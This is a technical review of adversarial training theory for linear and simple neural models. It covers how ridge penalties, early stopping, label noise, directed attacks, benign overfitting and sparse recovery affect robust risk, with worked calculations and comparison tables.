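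For very large λ, the weights can be calculated directly from aⱼ, the average of yᵢxᵢⱼ over the training examples. For the relevant feature, a₁ is close to 0.80, the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian. For each irrelevant feature, aⱼ is random with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.032 for 1,000 examples. With consistent perturbations, the weight on the relevant feature is proportional to a₁. The weight on an irrelevant feature is proportional to aⱼ moved toward zero by ε, and it is zero if |aⱼ| is at most ε. When ε = 0.1, which is more than three standard deviations, only about 12 of the 7,999 irrelevant features have nonzero weight.

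The table compares this limit with the robust max-margin classifier and the true weights, for 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and ε = 0.1. The robust max-margin row comes from an approximate numerical solution of the limiting problem in Theorem 4.1. All margins are measured on the training data under attack, with weights of length 1.

| Classifier | Irrelevant features used | Average margin | Smallest margin | Standard risk | Robust risk |
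|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust max-margin (λ → 0) | about 530 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 7% | 30% |
| very large λ | about 12 | 0.80 | below 0 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| true weights | 0 | 0.80 | about 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The robust max-margin classifier has by far the largest minimum margin and the highest risks. To achieve that margin, it uses about 530 irrelevant features, and nearly half of the training examples lie exactly at the minimum margin. The strongly penalized classifier has average and minimum margins similar to those of the true weights. Its robust risk is low enough to make it useful, unlike that of any ridge model in the regression examples with 8 times as many features as training examples.

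The same calculation explains why a budget of 0.05 gave poor results. It is only about 1.6 standard deviations of aⱼ, so about 900 irrelevant features keep some weight. Training with the larger budget removes more of them, and the resulting classifier is much more robust, even to the stronger attack.

Donhauser and colleagues support their conjecture with simulations at the same size and budget. As λ varied, the ratio of ‖θ‖₁ to ‖θ‖₂ closely tracked the robust risk. Increasing λ raised the average attacked margin and lowered the smallest one. The correlation between the ratio and the robust risk would not by itself show that sparsity causes the improvement, but the risk formula partly explains why it would, since ‖θ⊥‖₁ determines how far an attacker can lower the margin. They do not prove that sparsity increases with λ throughout the range, and this does not follow from Theorem 4.1.

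The conjecture also depends on the sparsity of θ*. Donhauser and colleagues chose a sparse θ* to suit training against ℓ∞ attacks, which favours sparse weights. If the true weights were spread evenly over all 8,000 features, each average aⱼ would have a mean of about 0.009, far below the budget of 0.1. Inconsistent training with a very large λ would then discard almost all of the signal and keep a few features selected mostly by chance, with a standard risk close to 50%.

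Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, derive limiting formulas for a wider range of attacks and penalties, and the standard risk again depends on the angle between the learned and true weights. They find that a penalty matched to the attack can give a more robust and more accurate model than other penalties, and that the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets stronger. For ℓ∞ attacks, the matched penalty is on ‖θ‖₁. A ridge penalty is therefore not the natural way to get sparse weights. It works in the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues partly because the attack already puts an ℓ1 term in the loss.

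### Where gradient descent starts and ends

The ℓ1 term also affects the classifier that training converges to. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that, for robustly separable data, continuous-time gradient descent on the attacked exponential loss converges in direction to the robust max-margin classifier from any starting point. They also describe this classifier as the one that minimizes ‖θ‖₂ plus a multiple of ‖θ‖₁, where the multiple grows with ε, while giving every unperturbed training example a margin of at least 1. Training against attacks therefore pushes the exact fit toward sparse weights, but the ‖θ‖₂ term still favours spreading weight over many features. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, instead converges to a fit with the smallest ‖θ‖₁.

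Early in training, gradient descent follows nearly the same direction as ridge with a very large λ. The weights start at zero, so the margins are small and the loss is almost linear. Each feature's weight therefore grows in proportion to aⱼ after the attack shrinks it toward zero by ε. For irrelevant features with |aⱼ| below ε, the attack term cancels any growth, keeping the weight near zero. With small steps, the path thus runs from the sparse classifier in the second row of the table to the robust max-margin classifier in the first. In regression, by contrast, both ridge and early stopping mainly shrink the exact fit, and the change in direction makes it slightly worse.

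Training can take a long time to approach its limit. Li and colleagues show that, without attacks, the direction of the weights converges at a rate of 1/log T after T steps, because the loss gradient shrinks as the margins grow. This slow convergence is probably why Donhauser and colleagues had to increase the step size so much to come close to the limit. In practice, it also leaves a long period in which training can be stopped early.

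*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for training and testing without attacks. It assumes that the labels follow a logistic model, so the same input can receive either label. The excess logistic risk, meaning the expected loss beyond the lowest achievable, goes to zero for early-stopped gradient descent but diverges to infinity if gradient descent runs to convergence. Early stopping needs polynomially many examples to bring the share of wrong predictions close to the lowest achievable, while any classifier that fits all the training labels can need exponentially many.

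Wu and colleagues also bound the angle between the early-stopped weights and those of ridge-penalized logistic regression. The angle matters because a linear classifier's risk depends only on the direction of its weights. Wu and colleagues' separation result relies on random labels, which are a form of noise, so it does not explain the noiseless case. Donhauser and colleagues saw no overfitting on noiseless data when they trained without attacks.

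Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting in networks may also arise partly because late training moves toward a particular classifier. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten twos from sevens in MNIST, against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Sign descent's robust test accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher on average over three runs. Gradient descent's robust test error rose late in training, but sign descent's did not. Without attacks, the two generalized about equally well. This fits the linear results, in which the harm comes from the particular perfect fit that training approaches. But the evidence in networks is only suggestive, because the experiment used three runs on one pair of digits and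 there is no formula for the networks' limits.

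## Changing the labels, the perturbations or the training of the classifier

On noiseless data, adversarial training without a penalty converges to the robust max-margin classifier, which is less robust than a ridge-penalized one. It converges there only if some classifier fits every attacked training example. Donhauser and colleagues made such a fit impossible by giving some training examples wrong labels or by letting training attacks cross the true boundary. Either change would normally harm a classifier, but both made the unpenalized one more robust. When they instead changed the type of attack, or trained without attacks, the benefit of a ridge penalty almost vanished.

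### Wrong labels that block a perfect fit

Donhauser and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the labels of 1,000 training examples with 8,000 features. They trained classifiers against consistent perturbations of size 0.1, without a penalty, and averaged the results over five draws of the data. With few flipped labels, some classifiers still fitted every perturbed example, including the mislabelled ones, and the training loss went to zero. With more flipped labels, no classifier could do this, and the loss stayed above zero. The robust risk then fell below that of the robust max-margin classifier trained on correct labels.

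The length of the weights probably explains this. When a perfect fit exists, the weights grow until only the smallest margins matter. If some attacked margins must be negative, longer weights increase the loss on those examples, so the total loss is lowest at a finite length. All the margins then influence the solution, as they do under a ridge penalty.

Wrong labels cannot help by preventing an exact fit in linear regression with more features than examples, because an exact fit exists whatever the labels are. Donhauser and colleagues note that in classification, for a given share of flipped labels, the robust max-margin classifier exists only when d/n is above some threshold. A model with more features would therefore need more wrong labels to block the fit.

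Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding label noise. Even where the noise prevented a perfect fit, the best ridge penalty gave a lower robust risk than no penalty. Like the noise, a penalty keeps the weights small, but it does so without corrupting the labels.

### Training attacks that cross the true boundary

Inconsistent training perturbations, which push inputs across the true boundary and so make their labels wrong, can have the same effect. The share of training inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary grows from about 8% at a budget of 0.1 to 16% at 0.2 and 24% at 0.3, calculated from the Gaussian distribution of the first feature.

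Donhauser and colleagues compared consistent and inconsistent training perturbations on 500 features, with either 200 or 1,000 examples and no penalty. The robust risks were similar for small budgets, but inconsistent training gave the more robust classifier for large ones. With 1,000 examples and a large budget, only consistent training could still bring the training loss to zero, even though there were twice as many examples as features.

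A perfect fit is possible even when 8% of inputs can cross the boundary. With 8,000 features and 1,000 examples, the unpenalized classifier fitted all the attacked examples at a budget of 0.1, using irrelevant features for those near the boundary. Once the budget is too large for a perfect fit, the weights stay finite. The attack subtracts ε‖θ‖₁ from every margin, so it acts like a penalty on ‖θ‖₁. This penalty favours sparse weights, and the true weights in these experiments have a single nonzero entry. The gain in robustness therefore probably depends on the true weights being sparse as well as on avoiding the perfect fit.

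In regression with squared loss, inconsistent Euclidean perturbations of any size keep the training loss above zero. If rᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ is the error on an unperturbed training example, the attacked loss expands to

(1/n)Σrᵢ² + ε²‖θ‖² + (2ε/n)‖θ‖Σ|rᵢ|

The second term is the ridge penalty that makes this training resemble ridge regression. The third penalizes the absolute size of each error, and at small perturbation budgets it is strong enough to keep the minimum at the exact fit.

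With isotropic noiseless data and 1,000 examples, the exact fit stops being a minimum, by calculation, when the perturbation budget exceeds roughly √(γ − 1)/3.4. The threshold is about 0.3 at γ = 2 and 0.8 at γ = 8, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. This agrees with an observation by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, cited by Donhauser and colleagues, that adversarial training flattens the double-descent peak near d = n.

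### Why Euclidean attacks and standard training show no gain

Donhauser and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1,000 examples against inconsistent Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5 and tested the classifiers with consistent perturbations of the same length. The robust risk was high at every d/n, and even the best ridge penalty hardly reduced it.

A Euclidean attack lowers every margin by ε‖θ‖₂. For weights of length 1 this is ε in every direction, so the attack does not change which direction maximizes the smallest margin, and the robust max-margin classifier is the same as the ordinary one. Donhauser and colleagues infer that Euclidean adversarial training gives roughly a rescaled copy of the classifier from standard training, and that a ridge penalty should not help because scale has no effect on a classifier's risk. An ℓ∞ attack, by contrast, favours sparse directions.

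This explains why Euclidean training resembles standard training. A ridge penalty does not help in standard training either, because here it hardly changes the direction of the weights. The training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another and have similar lengths, so giving every example the same margin takes about the same amount of each yᵢxᵢ. The max-margin weights therefore point nearly along the sum of the yᵢxᵢ, and the ridge weights approach the direction of that sum as λ grows.

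At d/n = 8, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is 0.275 for the max-margin classifier and 0.272 for a very large λ. Both misclassify about 41% of unperturbed inputs. Under consistent Euclidean attacks of length 0.5, both have a robust risk of about 61%, which is worse than always predicting the same label. (These figures are calculations for the limit of large d and n.)

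Standard training looks even worse when the test attack is ℓ∞. Donhauser and colleagues found that its robust risk was at its maximum for d above n and a test budget of 0.1. Standard training spreads weight over all the irrelevant features, and with 8,000 of them the attack lowers the margin by nearly 7 for weights of length 1, while typical margins are around 1. Donhauser and colleagues report no overfitting in this experiment, but the robust risk could not have risen any further. The flat standard risk is better evidence that a ridge penalty makes little difference.

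At this size, adversarial training against the ℓ∞ attack works much better than ordinary training, even without a penalty. The robust max-margin classifier misclassifies about 7% of unperturbed inputs, compared with 41% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training helps here because the attack acts almost entirely on irrelevant features, which discourages the learner from using them.

### Attacks aimed at the signal

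If the attack acts on the relevant feature instead, adversarial training discourages the learner from using the signal. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove that when there are few examples, this can make a classifier less robust than one trained normally, even against the attack used in training.

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals yr/2, so the two classes are a distance r apart along it, and the other d − 1 features are Gaussian noise with variance σ². The attack, which they call directed, can change only the first feature, by at most ε. This perturbation is parallel to the true weights, but as long as ε is below r/2, it leaves the label unchanged and the true weights classify every attacked input correctly.

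Training against a directed attack of size ε_tr is the same as training on data whose first feature has shrunk from yr/2 to y(r/2 − ε_tr). Let M be the largest margin that a classifier whose weight vector has length 1 can achieve on the training data using only the irrelevant features. With more irrelevant features than examples, M is positive even though these features contain no information about the label. In the max-margin classifier, the ratio of the weight on the first feature to the length of the weights on the irrelevant features is (r/2 − ε_tr)/M. Increasing ε_tr doesn't change M, so it reduces the weight on the first feature.

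For a test budget ε_te, the robust error is

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te)/(σM))

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. It increases with ε_tr for every test budget below r/2, so the best training budget is always zero. M is close to σ√(d/n), and Clarysse and colleagues prove that it lies within about σ of this value with high probability. The damage therefore depends on having few examples for the number of features. They extend the theorem to attackers with a limited ℓ1 budget, who do the most harm by spending all of it on the feature with the largest weight, here the signal.

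Their main simulation has 1,000 features, 50 examples, r = 12, σ = 1 and a test budget of 4, which makes M about 4.4. The errors in the table are calculated from the formulas, not reported results. Susceptibility is the share of test inputs whose predicted label the attacker can change.

| Training budget | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | below 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
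| 2 | below 0.01% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 31% | 32% |

Training against the same attack used at test time raises the robust error from 0.3% to 18%. Clarysse and colleagues ran adversarial logistic regression on five random datasets with training budgets from 1 to 5, for up to ten million passes over the data. The increase in robust error closely followed the lower bound in their theorem.

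In the table, the standard error barely moves up to a budget of 4, and nearly all of the damage comes from higher susceptibility. This does not fit their explanation that adversarial training does harm because it lowers susceptibility but raises the standard error by more. They give a better account in their appendix, where they note that susceptibility first rises with the training budget, while the classifier is still near the true weights, and falls only later. The trade-off does appear for r = 6 and a test budget of 2.5, where raising the training budget from 1 to 2 lowers susceptibility from 40% to 35% but raises the standard error from 8% to 24% and the robust error from 41% to 45% (also calculated).

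In simulations with 10,000 features and a training budget of 4.5, Clarysse and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of training first widened and then narrowed as d/n grew, because standard training also fails when there are too few examples to learn the signal. By the formula, the gap is about 24 percentage points at d/n = 20, 29 at 50 and 22 at 200.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, had already found that adversarial training on finite data can lower standard accuracy, even when the best predictor does well on both attacked and unperturbed inputs. In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial training lowers robust accuracy itself, which it is meant to improve.

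This harm is distinct from that of exact fitting, because standard and adversarial training both end in a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and differ only in how far the attack has shrunk the signal. A ridge penalty would not help. As λ grows very large, M in the error formula is replaced by the slightly larger σ√((d − 1)/n), so at a training budget of 4 the robust error rises from 17.9% to 18.5% (calculated here). The remedy is to leave the attack out of training. By contrast, in the sparse ℓ∞ experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, leaving it out would badly hurt robustness, and a ridge penalty or early stopping helps.

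### Directed attacks on images

Clarysse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They built a version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on random backgrounds, and used it to further train networks pretrained on ImageNet. One attack made the bird brighter or darker by up to 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Another added motion blur to the bird. Neither attack changed the background, and a person could still recognize the bird.

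With 20 training images, a larger perturbation budget in adversarial training increased the robust error under both the blur and the lighting attack. Adversarial training helped against the blur with 50 images, and it also helped against the lighting attack with enough images. In the small-sample experiments, susceptibility fell slightly but the standard error rose by more, which matches the trade-off Clarysse and colleagues describe.

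Clarysse and colleagues report that early stopping narrowed the gap in robust error between adversarial and standard training but did not close it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, the robust error was 33.5% for early-stopped adversarial training and 29.1% for early-stopped standard training. These averages have no error bars, and 20 images is a very small sample, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

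In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 500 training images, the attack used black squares of 2 × 2 pixels. Searching more thoroughly for the most damaging square during training made the network less robust at test time. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack, but it makes sense if a better search covers more of the object.

The effect disappeared when the attack was not aimed at the object. With small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations of the Waterbirds images, adversarial training raised the standard error but lowered the robust error, even with few training images. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, standard training gave a robust error of 100%.

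## Two analyses in which noise does the damage

Flipped labels made the unpenalized classifier more robust because they kept it from fitting the training data perfectly. A model that does fit wrong labels exactly can do worse under attack than always predicting zero, even if it is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. Hao and Zhang prove this for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. Peng and Yang prove a related result for every interpolator, in a setting where the true function need not be linear.

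### The weights that fit label errors

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies benign overfitting, where the minimum-norm interpolator fits noisy labels exactly, yet its standard risk goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This cannot happen with isotropic inputs and a fixed γ above 1, because the standard risk then stays above 1 − 1/γ. Benign overfitting requires inputs that vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in a huge number of others.

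The weak directions absorb the label errors. Let T be the sum of the variances over all the weak directions. The weak part of each training input then has a squared length of about T, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To fit an error ξᵢ in one label, the interpolator adds ξᵢ/T times the weak part of that input to its weights. This raises the prediction for that example by ξᵢ and barely changes the others. The added weights have squared length ξᵢ²/T, so for n examples with noise variance σ² the total is about

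nσ²/T

An ordinary test input is nearly perpendicular to all of these added weights, so they hardly affect its prediction, but an attacker can move the input along them.

For example, suppose that one strong feature with variance 1 determines the true value, and that a million irrelevant features each have variance 0.00001, so that T = 10. The learner has 1,000 examples with noise variance 0.2. The table gives the risks under consistent perturbations with ε = 0.4. (These figures are calculations, not reported results.)

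| Model | Labels | Standard risk R | Orthogonal component P | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact fit | perfect | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| exact fit | noisy | 0.0005 | 20 | 3.3 |
| ridge, λ = 0.03 | noisy | 0.0017 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| ridge, λ = 0.15 | noisy | 0.019 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| regression on the strong feature alone | noisy | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The exact fit to noisy labels explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the true values on ordinary inputs, but its robust risk is more than three times that of the zero predictor. The standard risk is measured on ordinary inputs, which vary along the attacked direction with a standard deviation of only about 0.003. A perturbation of 0.4 is more than 100 times larger than that. In the same setting, an exact fit to noiseless labels is both accurate and robust.

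Theorem 1 of Hao and Zhang is the general version. It assumes that, as n grows:

- the number of strong directions becomes negligible compared with n
- the effective number of weak directions, which is T² divided by the sum of their squared variances, becomes much larger than n
- the weak directions carry a vanishing part of the signal, and the fit recovers nearly all of the signal in the strong ones
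- the noise variance σ² is much larger than T/n

Under these conditions, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero and its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed budget. The first three conditions make the overfitting benign, and the fourth makes nσ²/T grow without limit. Hao and Zhang allow all perturbations within the Euclidean budget, including inconsistent ones, but in the example these would raise the robust risk of the noisy exact fit only from 3.3 to 3.4.

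The divergence can be slow. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the variance of the i-th direction is about 1/i and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). Then nσ²/T grows like n^(1/4), so doubling it takes 16 times as much training data. Another of their examples needs about 50 trillion features for 100 training points. The theorem identifies a real mechanism, but a realistic dataset may be far from the limit it describes.

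Hao and Zhang also extend the result to neural networks with one hidden layer whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. Such a network is nearly linear in its weights. The proof requires many more input dimensions than examples, and many more neurons than the square of the number of input dimensions.

### What a ridge penalty can fix

In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.15 lowers the robust risk from 3.3 to 0.059 but raises the standard risk nearly fortyfold. Theorem 2 of Hao and Zhang generalizes this trade-off. It adds the assumptions that the variances and the true weights both shrink slowly from one direction to the next, and that the noise is not strong enough to hide the signal. Write R(λ) for the standard risk with penalty λ and R_adv(λ) for the adversarial risk. Then for every λ > 0,

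R(λ)/(‖θ*‖²R(0)) + R_adv(λ)/ε² → ∞

The proof covers three ranges of λ. If λ is below about T/n, the penalty is too weak to remove the weights that fit the noise, so the adversarial risk still diverges. If λ exceeds the largest input variance, the model misses a constant share of the signal. In between, Hao and Zhang show that the standard risk and the squared length of the weights cannot both be small, because their product has a lower bound.

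The first term of the sum compares the ridge fit with the exact fit, whose standard risk R(0) also goes to zero. The theorem therefore allows a ridge fit's standard risk to go to zero while its adversarial risk stays bounded, as long as the standard risk falls more slowly than R(0). This happens in the example with variances of about 1/i. With λ = n^(−1/3), the standard risk goes to zero and the adversarial risk ends up no higher than that of the true weights (calculated here, partly from Hao and Zhang's bounds). Their summary that the two risks cannot be small at the same time is thus too strong if "small" means close to zero. A learner who wants robustness has to accept slower convergence than the exact fit's, but the standard risk can still go to zero.

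The trade-off also depends on the exact fit's standard risk being hard to lower. Hastie and colleagues prove that, with isotropic inputs and noisy labels, the best ridge penalty gives a lower standard risk than the exact fit at every γ, so a moderate penalty lowers both standard and robust risk.

Hao and Zhang note that if the variances or the true weights shrink quickly, a learner can do well on both risks by keeping only the few most important directions. The last row of the table shows such a model. They add that the number of directions to keep is hard to choose, because the learner rarely knows the variances well enough.

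### A lower bound for every interpolator

Hao and Zhang's theorems leave open whether some other exact fit would be more robust. Peng and Yang answer this question for nonparametric regression, where the learner assumes only that the true function is smooth. The inputs fill the unit cube in a fixed dimension d, and the attacker can move a test input by up to r in any direction. They call an estimator δ-interpolating if its prediction at each training input is within δ of that input's label, so δ = 0 means an exact fit.

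They measure an estimator by its worst risk over all true functions of a given smoothness. Without any requirement to fit the training labels, the best achievable risk is a sum of two terms. One grows with r, because the true function itself changes when the input moves, and the other shrinks with n. For δ-interpolating estimators, Peng and Yang prove that a third term is unavoidable. It is the average over test points of

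expected maximum of (|ξᵢ| − δ)², over the training inputs within r of the test point

where errors smaller than δ count as zero. The reason is simple if the true function is zero everywhere, which is the case their proof uses. Each training label is then pure noise, and the estimator must predict at least |ξᵢ| − δ in absolute value at training input i. The attacker moves the test input to whichever training input within reach has the largest error.

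Peng and Yang also show that no larger term is needed. They take a non-interpolating estimator with the best possible rate and change it only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs, so that it fits the labels exactly. Ordinary test inputs almost never fall in these neighbourhoods, so the changes add negligible error on them.

How much the spikes increase the risk under attack depends on δ. If δ is above a certain multiple of √(log n), the spikes do not worsen the rate, because the largest of n Gaussian errors is only about σ√(2 log n), and the estimator can ignore nearly all of them. If δ is at most a constant multiple of σ, the increase depends on nr^d, which is roughly the number of training inputs within reach of the attacker. When nr^d is close to zero, the extra term in the risk is about nr^d. When it is about 1 or more, the risk no longer goes to zero as n grows. When it exceeds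 a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nr^d), and always predicting zero eventually does better.

These bounds apply to neural networks of any architecture that fit their training labels closely enough. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* similarly covers every interpolating classifier, for any input distribution confined to a bounded region. It cites Sanyal and colleagues' finding that adversarial training does not memorise wrong labels, so this mechanism may matter less for networks trained that way.

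### When more data makes an exact fit worse

With a fixed r, more training data puts more label errors within the attacker's reach, which increases the risk. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A higher input dimension helps because the training inputs are further apart. For 1,000 examples, the radius n^(−1/d) at which the risk stops going to zero is 0.001 in one dimension and about 0.37 in seven (calculated, ignoring constants).

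Peng and Yang tested this in simulations with one input feature between −2 and 2 and label noise of variance 0.5. The baseline was local polynomial regression, which fits a smooth curve to nearby points and does not interpolate. They also modified this curve at the training inputs to bring it within a chosen distance of each label. The table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions for the true function x³ − x and 80 examples.

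| Method | Largest miss allowed on training labels | Loss without attack | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| local polynomial | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| modified local polynomial | about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| modified local polynomial | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| local polynomial with a singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| minimum-norm neural network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

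The first three methods have the same loss without an attack because they differ only at the training inputs. The singular kernel gives unlimited weight to a training point as the test input approaches it, so the curve passes through every label. This kernel is nearly as accurate as the baseline on ordinary inputs, but its loss is more than five times as high under attack. The neural network's results varied widely between repetitions, so its figures are the least certain.

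For another function, x + cos(3x), and r = 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 lowered the baseline's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel fit's loss from 1.233 to 2.246. Label noise explains almost all of this rise. The attacker can reach about 4 training inputs on average when there are 80 and about 15 when there are 300. The largest squared value among 4 draws of the noise averages about 1.2, and among 15 draws about 2.2 (calculated here).

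Peng and Yang then trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict fuel economy, using 300 of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG dataset for training. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, the median test error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681. The median error under attacks of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attacked error was lowest at about epoch 20, and the ordinary error at about epoch 30. The standard errors at epoch 1,000 were large, at 0.253 for the ordinary error and 1.213 for the attacked error.

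The attacked error rose less when the network used all the available features. Peng and Yang attribute this to the higher dimension, but lower noise could also explain it. Two cars with the same weight and horsepower can differ in fuel economy because of their engines or their age. If the network uses only those two features, these differences act as noise, and adding the other features removes some of it. The experiment changes both the dimension and the effective noise, so it doesn't show which one caused the smaller increase in error.

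More data can also hurt robustness without noise. For the minimum-norm interpolator on noiseless isotropic data with 8,000 features and ε = 0.4, the formulas for the exact fit give a robust risk of 1.055 with 80 examples, 1.098 with 600, and 1.019 with 2,000. The first few hundred examples add weight on irrelevant directions faster than they reduce the error. But this effect is small and reverses with enough examples, whereas the noise term in Peng and Yang's bound keeps growing.

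Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found a stronger version by rescaling the inputs so that their typical length stays the same as features are added. The squared length of the minimum-norm weights is then about r²n + σ²/(1/n − 1/d), where r² is the squared length of the true weights before rescaling. Both terms grow with n, so a Euclidean attack of fixed size does more damage as the training set grows, even when σ = 0. This rescaling is equivalent to keeping the original inputs and multiplying the attack size by √d, so the attacks are very large.

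### Why these results do not rule out noiseless harm

Hao and Zhang remark that without noise, the exact fit is a projection of the true weights and "always robust to adversarial attacks". They conclude that the lack of robustness comes from fitting noise. This doesn't contradict Donhauser and colleagues, because "robust" here means only that the adversarial risk stays bounded. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so an attacker can't change the exact fit's predictions more than those of the true weights.

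A predictor with bounded risk can still do worse than always predicting zero. With isotropic inputs, perfect labels, γ = 4 and ε = 0.4, the exact fit has a risk of 1.066 if the attacker can use any perturbation, as Hao and Zhang assume. The zero predictor has a risk of 1, and the ridge fit with λ = 3.5 has a risk of 0.976 (calculated here). Ridge therefore has lower risk than the exact fit under both their attacks and consistent ones, so the choice of perturbations does not explain the disagreement.

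Hao and Zhang call the adversarial effect found by Donhauser and colleagues mild, which is fair compared with their own result. In the noiseless isotropic model, P cannot exceed a quarter of the squared length of the true weights, while in Hao and Zhang's setting it has no upper limit. Isotropic inputs also limit the damage from noise. The weights that fit the noise are almost perpendicular to θ*, so it adds σ²/(γ − 1) to both R and P. The table compares this increase with the noiseless value of P for σ² = 0.2 (own calculations).

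| γ | P without noise | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.109 | 0.029 |

Noise adds the larger of the two amounts when σ² exceeds (1 − 1/γ)². Near the interpolation threshold, a little noise is enough, but at γ = 8 the noise variance would have to exceed about 77% of the variance of the true values. With isotropic inputs, all directions are equally weak and T equals d, so the general estimate nσ²/T becomes σ²/γ, which is close to σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is large. The estimate diverges in Hao and Zhang's setting because the total variance of the weak directions is small compared with nσ².

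Peng and Yang's results are compatible with noiseless harm for a different reason. With perfect labels, their extra term is zero, and their construction gives an interpolator that reaches the best rate for noisy data. But rates ignore constant factors, so they would not reflect the roughly 6% by which regularization lowers the robust risk in the noiseless isotropic model at γ = 4. Peng and Yang also hold the dimension fixed as n grows, so a linear model with perfect labels eventually has at least as many examples as features. The exact fit is then θ* itself, and the noiseless harm disappears.

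## Exact fits that recover a sparse truth

In noiseless regression, the true weights θ* fit every training example exactly, and their robust risk under consistent perturbations is zero. The exact fits that did badly were the ones gradient descent finds. So exact fitting need not harm robustness if a learner who doesn't know θ* can find a better exact fit. When θ* is sparse (most of its entries are zero), the learner can often find θ* itself.

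### Recovery by the smallest ℓ1 norm

Basis pursuit chooses the weight vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm ‖θ‖₁ among all those that fit the training data exactly. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) shows that this vector is the true θ* if and only if every change to θ* that leaves the training predictions unchanged increases the ℓ1 norm.

The two-feature example, with θ* = (1, 0) and the single training input (0.6, 0.8), fails this test. Moving the weights in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) leaves the prediction unchanged and takes more from the first weight than it adds to the second. The ℓ1 norm falls, and basis pursuit ends at (0, 0.75), which ignores the relevant feature. Its robust risk at ε = 0.4 is 2.25, against 0.92 for the minimum-norm interpolator. If the training input were (0.8, 0.6), the corresponding direction would be (−0.6,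 0.8), the ℓ1 norm would rise, and basis pursuit would return θ*. With one Gaussian example, it succeeds in half of all draws. (These figures and the other risks in this section are calculations, not reported results.)

More examples help because they leave fewer directions in which the weights can move without changing the fit. Sparsity helps because the set of vectors with a given ℓ1 norm has corners at sparse vectors, and only a narrow cone of directions from a corner reduces the norm. The corresponding set for the Euclidean norm has no corners, and small steps in half of all directions shorten any given vector. With fewer examples than features, some change that preserves the fit therefore almost always shortens θ*.

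Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the size of the cone by its Gaussian width, the average of the largest inner product between a random Gaussian vector and a unit vector in the cone. For Gaussian inputs, recovery is likely once the number of examples exceeds the squared width. If θ* has s nonzero entries, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2s·log(d/s) + 5s/4 + 1

with the natural logarithm. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) adds the converse, that recovery fails with high probability when n is clearly below the squared width. The formula overestimates the width, so the table also gives the squared width itself, evaluated numerically for d = 8,000.

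| Nonzero entries of θ* | Examples that suffice by the formula | Squared width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | about 90 |
| 50 | 572 | about 340 |
| 100 | 1,003 | about 580 |
| 200 | 1,727 | about 985 |

With 1,000 examples, basis pursuit should thus recover θ* if it has at most about 200 nonzero entries. For 10 nonzero entries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theorem bounds the probability of failure below 10⁻⁸⁰.

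These guarantees hold for a θ* chosen before the training inputs are drawn. In *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, Rudelson and Vershynin prove that a single random set of inputs works for every s-sparse θ* at once if n is at least 11.7·s·(1.5 + log(d/s)). For s = 10 and d = 8,000, the bound is 958 examples, so 1,000 are still enough.

### Zero robust risk without a penalty

When basis pursuit returns θ*, its standard risk and its orthogonal component are both zero, so no consistent perturbation of any size changes its error. Adding a positive ℓ1 penalty then increases the risk. The training error is at its minimum at θ*, so shrinking θ* slightly barely increases that error but lowers the penalty in proportion to the shrinkage, and the penalized solution moves away from θ*. By contrast, a small ridge penalty always improves the minimum-norm interpolator in the same model.

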